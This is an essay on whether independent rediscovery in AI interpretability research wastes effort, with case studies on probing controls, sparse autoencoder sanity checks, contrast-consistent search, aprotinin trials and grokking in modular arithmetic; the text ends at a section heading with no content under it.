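# Independent rediscovery in alignment research: wasted effort or productive reframing?

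## What counts as rediscovery, and who is accused of it

Independent rediscovery happens when researchers reach a result or method that others have already published, without taking it from them. The history of science has many examples, and critics often accuse AI alignment research of adding to them. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The accusations mostly concern their work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and output, because other academic communities were already studying the same kinds of network.

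In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher who shares the safety community's concerns, wrote that the AI safety interpretability community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. In a survey of interpretability that Casper had helped to write, only four of 21 subsections drew in significant part on that community's work, so there was much outside research it could have overlooked.

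Casper's examples differed in kind. One was a method that uses a language model's internal state to detect dishonest answers. Its inventors gave it a new name and did not discuss earlier work of the same type. Another was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Casper considered this largely an old subject under a new name. A third was only a resemblance between explaining a network, which requires writing down a program that does what the network does, and generating programs automatically, which computer scientists have long studied. One reader objected that this resemblance might be a reason to read more widely but was far too weak to count as reinvention. Another rejected the premise and defended reinvention and reframing as valuable in themselves.

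The next year, *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gave the fullest account of who was reinventing whose work. It described two communities that had come to study the same language models. The older one, NLP interpretability, grew out of natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language. Its members were publishing analyses of how networks represent grammar by 2016 and held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. In 2020, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave the subject its own track at its main conference.

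Chris Olah coined the newer community's name, mechanistic interpretability, for the Circuits articles on image networks that he and other OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. The work turned to language models in 2021, after researchers from the project had moved to the AI company Anthropic. Until mid-2023, members of the community shared most of their findings on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops, and seldom in academic venues.

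Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers between the communities by their lead authors' background and contacts, and "mechanistic interpretability" has that social sense here too. Other writers use the phrase for a kind of method. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserve it for work that both examines a network's internals and makes causal claims by intervening on them. Some people now apply it to all interpretability. Methods are a poor guide to who belongs to which community. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, covers 140 papers that it classes as mechanistic, and their two most frequent approaches are probing and behavioural testing, both long familiar in NLP. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, note that probing existed well before mechanistic interpretability and is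 now often treated as a mechanistic method.

Open friction began when the newer community started publishing at academic conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected NLP researchers' reactions on social media. Jacob Andreas wrote that he was pleased to see "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper on interpreting and controlling language models had ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Tim Davidson wrote that he was both excited and concerned to see mechanistic researchers rediscover manifolds (curved geometric shapes), and recommended an earlier paper to anyone who wanted "to skip some steps".

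These are remarks on social media, selected by two authors who had themselves published in the older community, and they come with no count of how many mechanistic papers repeat earlier ones. Later accounts add less evidence than they seem to, because they draw on the same material. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report the complaint about "rediscovering" but rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe for the history. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer in late 2025, quotes words from the same posts but widens the complaint to AI safety research as a whole. These sources document the resentment well but don't establish how much work was duplicated. Saphra and Wiegreffe also acknowledge that some of the work was new. They call the circuits approach novel within computer vision and grant that the work on induction heads, pairs of network components that together continue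 a repeated pattern, went beyond earlier studies of such components one at a time.

### Activations, features and linear probes

The method in Andreas's joke is simple, and most of the disputed cases use the same few ideas. A language model turns each word of a text into a list of numbers, and each of its layers computes a new list from the previous ones. These lists are called activations, and in a large model each has thousands of entries.

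A feature is a property of the input that the network represents somewhere in those numbers. Barez and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which a single entry is large whenever the word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes it. Single entries often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed weighting of all the entries.

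Take an invented network whose activations have only three entries. It produces (3, 4, 1) for "blue", (2, 4, 0) for "navy" and (0, 1, 2) for "chair". Multiply the entries by the weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0 and add up, and the three words score 5.0, 4.4 and 0.8. Subtract 3 from each score, and the two blue words come out positive and the chair negative. This is a linear probe. In general form it is

ŷ = g(w · h + b),

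where h is the activation, w the list of weights, b the offset (here −3), and g a function that turns the score into a prediction. Researchers do not pick w and b by hand as in this example. They collect many words labelled "blue" or "not blue" and fit the values that make the fewest errors.

A successful probe shows that someone can read the property off the activations, but not that the network uses it, since later layers may ignore the information. To test this, a researcher has to alter the activation along the direction w and see whether the output changes. In the second half of the 2010s, NLP researchers trained probes for properties such as parts of speech and sentence length, and argued at length about what the results meant. People therefore remark on it when a probing paper from 2022 or 2023 leaves that work out.

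### Four things that the charge runs together

"Reinvented, reframed, or renamed" covers at least four different events, and there is no reason to expect them to cost the same.

Multiple discovery is when two teams find the same thing at about the same time. Barez and colleagues mention a pair from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, and describe SelfIE as concurrent work with closely related motives and methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a fresh prompt so that the language model itself puts the activation's content into words. Dates are the main evidence for multiple discovery, because when two papers appear close together, neither team is likely to have learned the idea from the other's publication. They may still have heard the same talks or shared colleagues.

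Reinvention in ignorance is different, because the earlier result could have been found. Steering vectors are probably an example. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its output, for example to make its tone more cheerful. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2022 paper on steering vectors by Subramani and colleagues, then a 2023 paper by Turner and colleagues. Turner got the idea in January 2023 from an experiment on a maze-solving network, and apparently believed that nobody had tried it on a language model.

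Dates show who was first, but not what the second team knew. A missing citation doesn't show it either, since authors leave out work they know but think unimportant, as well as work they don't know. Belinkov's complaint about five ignored years fits both explanations. The best evidence is a statement by the authors about what they had read and when, but such statements are uncommon. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, gives one in *Methodological disaster zone*, his annotated lyrics for a 2026 song about interpretability. He writes that his co-author Atticus Geiger independently rediscovered a technique for swapping activations between two runs of a network, and that the team learned of the earlier paper before publishing and cited it extensively. Potts has a reason to call the rediscovery independent, but he acknowledges in the same passage that the other paper came first, which makes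 his account easier to believe.

The technique that Geiger rediscovered is also an example of renaming. Potts calls it an "interchange intervention", and many others call it "activation patching". To establish that only the name differs, one has to check whether both procedures produce the same numbers when given the same network and inputs. Citations help little with this, because an author can cite a predecessor and still give its method a second name, and an author who has never heard of the predecessor may choose the same name.

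In deliberate reframing, researchers start from a known idea and acknowledge it. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, is a clear example from alignment theory, outside interpretability. It presents an approach to learning and decision-making that "builds on" imprecise probability, an established theory that represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The sequence applies this approach to the problem of what a learning agent should do when the true state of the world is not among the hypotheses it can consider. Because the sequence names its source at the outset, it is not rediscovery. It still needs to show that the reframing leads to new questions, experiments or uses, since otherwise it only renames the existing theory.

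The same piece of work can fit several of these descriptions, depending on which predecessor it is compared with. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break an activation down into a few features from a large learned dictionary. Barez and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of research into sparse coding and dictionary learning, which would make them open reuse. But Potts complains that early contributions have had far less credit than they deserve, including SPINE, a 2017 method that applied a sparse autoencoder to word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). They can both be right, since a team may know the earlier work in neuroscience and miss the earlier work in NLP. However, Barez and colleagues are judging afterwards where other people's ideas came from, so their statement doesn't establish what the builders of the first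 large sparse autoencoders had read.

### What it would mean for a rediscovery to pay off

Compared with no work at all, almost any competent rediscovery looks good, because at the end of it there is a working method and a group of people who understand it. That comparison is too easy. The relevant one is with what the same people would probably have done had they known the earlier work and built on it:

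gain from rediscovery = value of what the team did − value of what the informed team would have done.

Suppose a team spends four months working out a method that is already published, then eight months extending it. An informed team spends one month reading and eight making the same extension. Rediscovery delayed the extension by three months, however useful it is. The first team does better only if the informed team would have done something worse, such as dropping the project as already finished or adopting an assumption from the published work that ruled out the extension. The first team's four months may also have produced something that reading could not, such as an independent check on the earlier result.

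John Wentworth applied a related test to discoveries in general in the LessWrong post *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*. Wentworth argued that a discovery probably had little counterfactual impact if someone else would have made it shortly afterwards anyway. This test compares the discovery with what the rest of the world would have found without the discoverer. By that standard, a rediscovered result adds nothing in itself, because someone else has already found it. Any value has to come from confirming the result, extending it, or bringing it to new people.

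A commenter under the same post showed how much even small shifts in timing could matter. The commenter imagined one important discovery a year, in a fixed order, each worth $1 billion a year. Making the 2025 discovery in 2024 would bring every later one forward by a year, adding $1 billion in each year that the pattern lasts. By the same arithmetic, months spent re-deriving a known result would delay everything that depends on the team's next step. The model is crude because it assumes a single sequence of discoveries. In practice, a slow team delays later discoveries only if no other team gets ahead of it.

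All such estimates are limited because nobody can observe what the team would have done if it had known the earlier work. Reading the literature changes which projects people choose as well as how fast they finish them, and the direction of these changes is hard to guess. Knowing about the older method would have saved little if it was not yet usable, either because its inventors designed it for much smaller systems or because it needed computing power that came later. The estimates also assume that the same people would have done the work, which is doubtful. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with interpretability's new popularity, and it is unclear how many of that community's members would have joined the field if they had first had to read several years of ACL papers.

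The record is probably biased too. People remember the rediscoveries that proved useful, and the rest leave few records, so case histories will tend to make rediscovery look more productive than it is.

A partial remedy is to look for real teams that knew the earlier work and attacked the same problem at about the same time. Their results give a rough baseline, although such teams will also differ in size, money and skill. This kind of comparison is too imprecise for a difference of a few months to mean much. It can settle only cases where an informed team would clearly have skipped an experiment that had already failed, or never have tried the thing that worked.

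## What rediscovery costs: repeated work and repeated mistakes

A team that doesn't know the earlier work can lose time reproducing a result that somebody has already published, which delays its next one. It may also leave out a comparison that researchers in the older field had learned to make, so its method looks better than it is. Someone then has to discover the flaw again, often by repeating an experiment from the older literature.

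Labour and delay are fairly easy to estimate. A team of four that spends three unnecessary months on a project loses one person-year, and nobody else loses time unless they were waiting for the team's next result. The harm from a missing comparison grows with the number of people who believe the result. If twenty teams of four each spend three months on follow-up work they would have dropped after seeing the comparison, together they lose twenty person-years.

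The missing comparison usually causes the largest part of the loss when a method becomes popular, but almost none of it when nobody takes the method up, and then most of the loss is labour. Discovering the flaw a second time might take one team only a few months of work, but the later that happens, the more work other people will have built on the first result. The numbers here are invented. Probing, and later sparse autoencoders, are a real case in which researchers left out the same comparison twice.

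### Why early probes misled

By 2018, NLP researchers had trained probes that read many grammatical properties off networks' activations with high accuracy, which suggested that the networks had learned grammar from plain text. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared networks trained on tasks such as translation and predicting the next word with a network left at its random starting weights, which could not have learned anything. They fitted probes to each network's activations. One probe gave every word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and another chose among 1,327 finer tags that also describe how a word combines with its neighbours. With all the labelled data available, the random network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained network on the first task and 8 points behind on the second.

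A random network scrambles its input but does not erase it. The activation for "dog" differs consistently from the activation for "run", so a probe with enough labelled examples can learn to recognise words and memorise their tags. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation in two ways. When they trained the probes on only 1% of the labelled data, which left little to memorise from, probes on the random network did worse than probes on every trained network, and worse even than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. When they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word instead of a tag, probes on the random network did better than probes on any trained one.

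Saphra and Wiegreffe later wrote of this episode that many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. That overstates Zhang and Bowman's result, because their random network did better than the trained one only on word identity. Still, a researcher who reported the probe's accuracy without comparing it to the random network's would have credited training with much of what the probe had done by itself.

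The next year, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it appeared. This is a control task. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

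selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with high selectivity does well on grammar and badly on arbitrary tags. Hewitt and Liang tried several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model in wide use at the time, with these results in percentage points:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
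| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one, but it could learn almost any set of tags. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of the same kind did slightly better on the arbitrary rule (93.0) than on the real grammar (92.3). Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably help.

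A random-network baseline runs the same probe on an untrained network, whereas a control task replaces the labels. The two methods can lead to different conclusions. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, which on its own suggests that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe relied much less on word identity in the second layer, so it must have been using something ELMo had learned.

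Not all NLP researchers accepted this way of measuring. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controlled baselines but objected to the design of the control. The control task gives each word one fixed tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb, so the best possible model for the task only memorises tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the activations, which removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had pointed the opposite way. A newcomer who read these papers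 would have learned that a control was necessary but would still have had to decide which one to use.

### The same problem in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can learn tens of thousands of features from one layer of a language model, far too many for people to inspect. So researchers often have a language model read passages where a feature is active and describe what the passages have in common. The model then uses that description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. If the predictions are accurate, researchers treat the feature as interpretable.

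Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on networks with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A second did the same but kept the trained word vectors, and a third used the model's weights from before training. They trained autoencoders on each version and scored 100 features from each. As a lower bound, they also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so the vectors didn't identify the words.

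The features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, and both scored far above the lower bound. The cause was probably the one Zhang and Bowman had found. Features from the random networks tended to respond to a single word, or very few, such as "trainers" or "papers". Such a feature is easy to describe and predict, and it requires only that the network keep words distinguishable. In the trained networks, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues saw this difference by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over the vocabulary, but the interpretability score did not reflect it.

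*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* was later retitled. The new title identifies the metrics as the problem, which is what the evidence supports. The paper does not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature stands for. They fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the directions could change during training but only within a small distance of their random starting points. The table gives the results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

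| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. To test concept detection, researchers pick the single feature that best predicts something like a text's sentiment or topic; guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. Korznikov and colleagues also measured interpretability, on which the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the one with near-random directions scored 0.88.

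Their abstract overstates the results by saying that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders. The abstract uses results from the autoencoder with random directions for concept detection and from the one with near-random directions for causal editing, but no single baseline matched the fully trained autoencoders on every measure. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on concept detection and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The near-random directions are also less random than they sound, since each could turn by up to 37 degrees during training.

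But the gaps are small for measures that researchers had used as evidence that an autoencoder finds real features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the concept detection scores may arise because, among 73,728 features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. Hewitt and Liang had made much the same point about large probes, which fit arbitrary labels because they have so many parameters.

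### Would reading about probing have brought the control sooner?

The autoencoder boom began with *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues), which Anthropic published on 4 October 2023. Heap and colleagues' paper appeared about fifteen months later, in January 2025. By then other researchers had built a good deal on the method. Saphra and Wiegreffe's 2024 history cites eleven follow-up works, and Heap and colleagues name the teams behind at least three of them as users of automated feature descriptions.

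Zhang and Bowman had shown that word identity survives random weights, so a reader of the probing papers would have had reason to worry that single-word features would also appear in a random network. The test was easy to run, since it needed only a network with random weights and the tools that researchers were already using.

However, Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues had already run a random control on a single-layer network. Alignment researchers could also have learned the lesson from work on images. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer, by randomising the network's weights and checking whether the maps changed. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" to set circuits research apart from saliency methods as criticism of this kind grew.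 Heap and colleagues cite the saliency test but neither of the probing papers, so they seem to have reached the control without using the literature that their community is accused of ignoring.

The older field had not been much quicker. Researchers began probing the inner layers of networks in 2016. Some NLP researchers were using random networks as baselines by 2017, and Zhang and Bowman's paper came out in September 2018, so the delay was between one and two years.

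For comparison, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is by a team that knew about Hewitt and Liang's control. Its probes predict which activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The team adapted the control by giving all activations from the same position the same random label. In a second control, they shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

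That paper presented the control together with the claim. The comparison is a little unfair, because the team was using probes and could reuse the control almost unchanged, whereas autoencoder researchers would first have had to notice that their tool could fail the way probes do. Knowing the probing work would probably have saved them some months, and perhaps most of the fifteen if it had prompted Bricken and colleagues to extend their own control to larger networks. It would not have guaranteed a faster result, since Bricken and colleagues already had the right experiment and the field still took more than a year to run it at scale. By November 2026 the lesson from probing had reached mechanistic interpretability, and Barez and colleagues present control tasks and selectivity in their survey of the field.

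### Contrast-consistent search

The dishonesty detector on Casper's list of renamed ideas is a smaller case. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as contrast-consistent search. The method looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labelled examples.

For each yes-or-no question, the method creates two texts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe cannot simply detect the word "yes". It then trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability p of being true, by minimising

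(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to answer wrongly.

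Casper thought "contrastive probing" was a better name for the method, and that "self-supervised" described it more accurately than "unsupervised", because it needs pairs of opposite statements. Casper called these points nitpicks and thought the approach was promising. The objection about the name is fair, but the work did more than rename an existing technique. An ordinary probe needs labels from someone who knows the right answers. Burns and colleagues wanted a method that could work when people do not know them, so they tried using logical consistency in place of labels.

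Later work weakened the case for the consistency part. Scott Emmons pointed out in May 2023 that principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reached 97% of the new method's accuracy when applied to the differences between the paired activations. Burns and colleagues' paper had already included this comparison. Most of the performance therefore came from the pairs and little from the new training objective. Two months earlier, Fabien Roger had found that random linear probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Roger also found more than twenty mutually perpendicular directions that did about as well as the one the method had chosen.

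Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that a probe can satisfy the consistency objective perfectly while tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. When they inserted one of two irrelevant words at random into each prompt, the probe often learned to detect the inserted word instead of the truth.

Probing researchers had spent years studying what a successful probe has found, and one of them would probably have tried random probes before publication. But the delay was short. Roger's test came about three months after the paper and the proof about a year after it, and Burns and colleagues had already included the baseline that later proved most revealing. Neglecting the older literature seems to have done much less harm here than it did with sparse autoencoders.

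### Counting the waste: trials of aprotinin

Nobody has counted the duplicated work in interpretability. In medicine, Fergusson, Glass and colleagues (2005) counted it for aprotinin, a drug surgeons used to reduce bleeding during heart operations, in *Randomized controlled trials of aprotinin in cardiac surgery*. They pooled the results of 64 trials published between 1987 and 2002, adding one trial at a time in order of date. By the twelfth trial, in June 1992, the pooled estimate had settled, showing that aprotinin cut the odds of needing a blood transfusion by about three quarters. Researchers published 52 more trials after that. The median report cited only 20% of the earlier trials, and only 7 of the 44 reports published after the largest trial, which had 1,784 patients, mentioned it.

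The aprotinin researchers worked in one field, used one name for the drug and could search the same databases. Duplication on this scale can happen within a single community that shares a vocabulary, so merging the communities in interpretability would not be enough to prevent it.

In other respects the comparison is loose. The trials all measured the same outcome, which is why Fergusson and colleagues could date when the question was closed. Interpretability has no such date, because a result about probes on a 2018 network does not establish what an autoencoder will do on a modern one. The kind of loss was also different. The aprotinin trials had proper control groups and kept getting the right answer about transfusion, so the loss lay in the repeated work itself, including the harm to placebo patients who went without a drug that reduced bleeding. Aprotinin is also a notorious example,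 so it is weak evidence of how common such waste is.

The repeated trials also left open whether aprotinin was as safe as the alternatives. In 2008 Fergusson and other researchers published a trial that compared it with two cheaper drugs used for the same purpose. The trial ended early because more of the patients on aprotinin were dying. Most of the earlier trials were far too small to detect such a difference. If researchers had treated the transfusion question as settled in 1992, they could have started a large enough trial many years sooner.

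## What a second, independent finding adds as evidence

Researchers who unknowingly repeat earlier work may at least have confirmed it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave duplication its best-known defence, starting with his 1961 paper *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. A singleton is a discovery that only one person makes, and a multiple is one that several people make independently. Merton thought singletons were the exceptions, whereas most writers had treated multiples as rare coincidences. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's work, quotes the 1961 paper's hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples".

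Merton argued that many apparent singletons would have become multiples if the first publication had not stopped the other attempts. Part of his evidence was that the physicist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other people later made the same discoveries. Merton also pointed out that scientists worry about being first, which suggests they expect someone else to get there soon. John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, counted this argument among Merton's more plausible ones. Merton and Elinor Barber also examined 264 multiples in detail. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1970) reported that 92% of those from before 1700 led to a serious fight over priority, against 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Scientists had apparently become less inclined to assume that a rival must have borrowed the idea.

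Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, replied to research funders who wanted to eliminate "wasteful duplication". He argued that nobody knows how many people must work on a hard problem before someone is likely to solve it, because the records omit those who failed. A funder who pays only one team may therefore get no solution. Published results also go unnoticed, and a second publication gives the field another chance to notice them. Merton spent only one sentence on the idea that a second finding confirms the first, and added that scientists have sometimes arrived independently at the same error. He admitted that he had barely formulated the question of how much duplication would be best.

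Rediscovery did little to advance Merton's own subject, the study of independent discoveries of the same thing. Scholars had been noticing such cases, and drawing the same conclusion from them, for at least a century and a half. Each seemed to start from the beginning, and Merton described the result as "repetition without extension".

Lists of multiple discoveries cannot show how common they are, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure the rate. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that someone else reaches the result first in about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one database, separate teams had worked on the same or a closely related protein in 2.9% of cases. The rate for American patents was about 0.02%. If the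 chance that somebody else publishes an idea stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54–67%. Clancy thinks duplication is more common for ideas known to be important. But a field that relied on accidental duplication to check its ordinary results would leave most of them unchecked.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reach a conclusion closer to Merton's. They studied 12,564 highly cited papers that had each displaced an earlier one, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They counted papers as multiples if they had displaced the same predecessor, and concluded that breakthroughs usually come in groups. However, this method shows only that several people started from the same place. One of their examples is the double helix, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently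 in the same year as James Watson and Francis Crick. Watson and Crick had used Franklin's measurements, so the two papers confirm each other much less strongly than they would have if they had used separate data.

### How far two results should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the value of a confirmation in numbers. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a reader gives a claimed effect a probability of 0.3, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Suppose also that a study reports the effect 80% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it is not. A positive result is then four times as likely if the effect is real, so it multiplies the odds by 4:

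- after one positive result, 0.43 × 4 = 1.71, a probability of 0.63
- after two independent positive results, 1.71 × 4 = 6.86, a probability of 0.87.

The second multiplication is valid only if the two teams' errors are unrelated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second team shares the first team's outcome, right or wrong, perhaps because both used the same faulty data. Once the first team has a positive result, the second gets one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the effect is real, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is not. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, so after both findings the reader should put the probability that the effect is real at 0.72. The table repeats the calculation for other degrees of sharing.

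| Chance of a shared outcome | Second result multiplies the odds by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.63 |

Even a 25% chance of sharing removes more than a third of the gain from the second study.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the second team has read the first team's paper. Teams that have never heard of each other will share an outcome if they rely on the same flawed dataset, tool or assumption, or start from the same earlier result, as the sparse autoencoder teams of autumn 2023 did. A team that knows the earlier paper well can still test its claim with a new method on new data. One risk of reading the paper is that people who know the expected answer may stop looking for mistakes once they get it. Not knowing the answer protects against this, but a team can get much the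 same protection by committing to its analysis before it sees any results.

### Periodic solutions to modular arithmetic

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Small networks that learn it often show "grokking", which means they first memorise their training examples and much later, quite suddenly, start to answer new ones correctly. In January 2023 two papers explained what such networks had learned, and both found that the networks turned numbers into waves.

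The method places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the angles for a and b, and compares the total with the angle for each possible answer c. For a prime modulus p and a whole-number frequency k, the score for c is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is highest, at 1, when c is right. One frequency is not enough in practice. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. So the network adds up several frequencies. One trained network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer wrong by one would score about −2.

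In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found those five frequencies by reverse-engineering a trained network. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) first wrote down weights that would solve the task, then checked that training led to nearly the same ones.

| | Gromov | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two fully connected layers | One-layer transformer |
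| Modulus in the main example | 97 | 113 |
| Share of examples used for training | About half | 30% |
| Penalty on large weights | None needed | Needed |
| Frequencies used | All | Five |
| Main evidence | Formula for the weights, compared with trained weights | Removing frequencies from a trained network |

The removal test was strong evidence by itself. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, and when they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it did slightly better than before. Gromov's formula adds a different kind of support. Each hidden unit combines a wave in *a* with a wave in *b*, and the formula sets the offsets so that the waves reinforce one another at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. In the trained networks, the offsets clustered around the values the formula requires. Because the networks and methods differed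 so much, the waves are unlikely to have come from a peculiarity of transformers or of one team's analysis.

Gromov knew that someone had already reported an answer, but still produced largely separate evidence. Gromov cites a blog post which argued that a person could reverse-engineer the algorithm a one-layer transformer learns for modular addition. This was probably the post Nanda and Tom Lieberum published in August 2022, an early version of the work in the January paper.

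The agreement also covers less than it first seems to. Two teams had confirmed that these networks use periodic weights, but not that they all use them in the same way. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, a 2026 paper on the theory of training, treats the two solutions as the same Fourier algorithm, named after the mathematical technique of breaking a signal into waves, but other researchers have found variations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues showed that networks can learn a different algorithm for the same task, which they called "pizza" to distinguish it from the original "clock", and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that when hidden units use the common ReLU rule, which replaces negative values with zero, the input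 weights look more like square waves than smooth ones. Gromov's main formula was for units that square their input instead.

A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), did more to settle part of the question than another experiment could have. It applies to a sufficiently wide two-layer network whose hidden units square their input and whose weights separate right answers from wrong ones by the largest possible margin. In such a network, every hidden unit must use a smooth wave of a single frequency, and the network as a whole must use every frequency. Gromov's networks fit this result, as expected, but the theorem does not cover the transformer, which used only five frequencies.

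Research on modular multiplication shows how teams using the same method can make the same mistake. Two earlier lines of work suggested that networks needed a dense mixture of frequencies to multiply, and therefore used a different, less interpretable algorithm than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mixture to the analysis. Researchers had looked for waves with the numbers in their usual order, which suits addition, but multiplication requires the order of the powers of a suitable base. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is second in that list and 6 is third, their product is the fifth entry, 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, a few clean frequencies appear, as they do for addition. Any number of teams using the usual order could have confirmed the dense mixture, and all of them would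 have been misled.

### A correction: networks that learn shuffles

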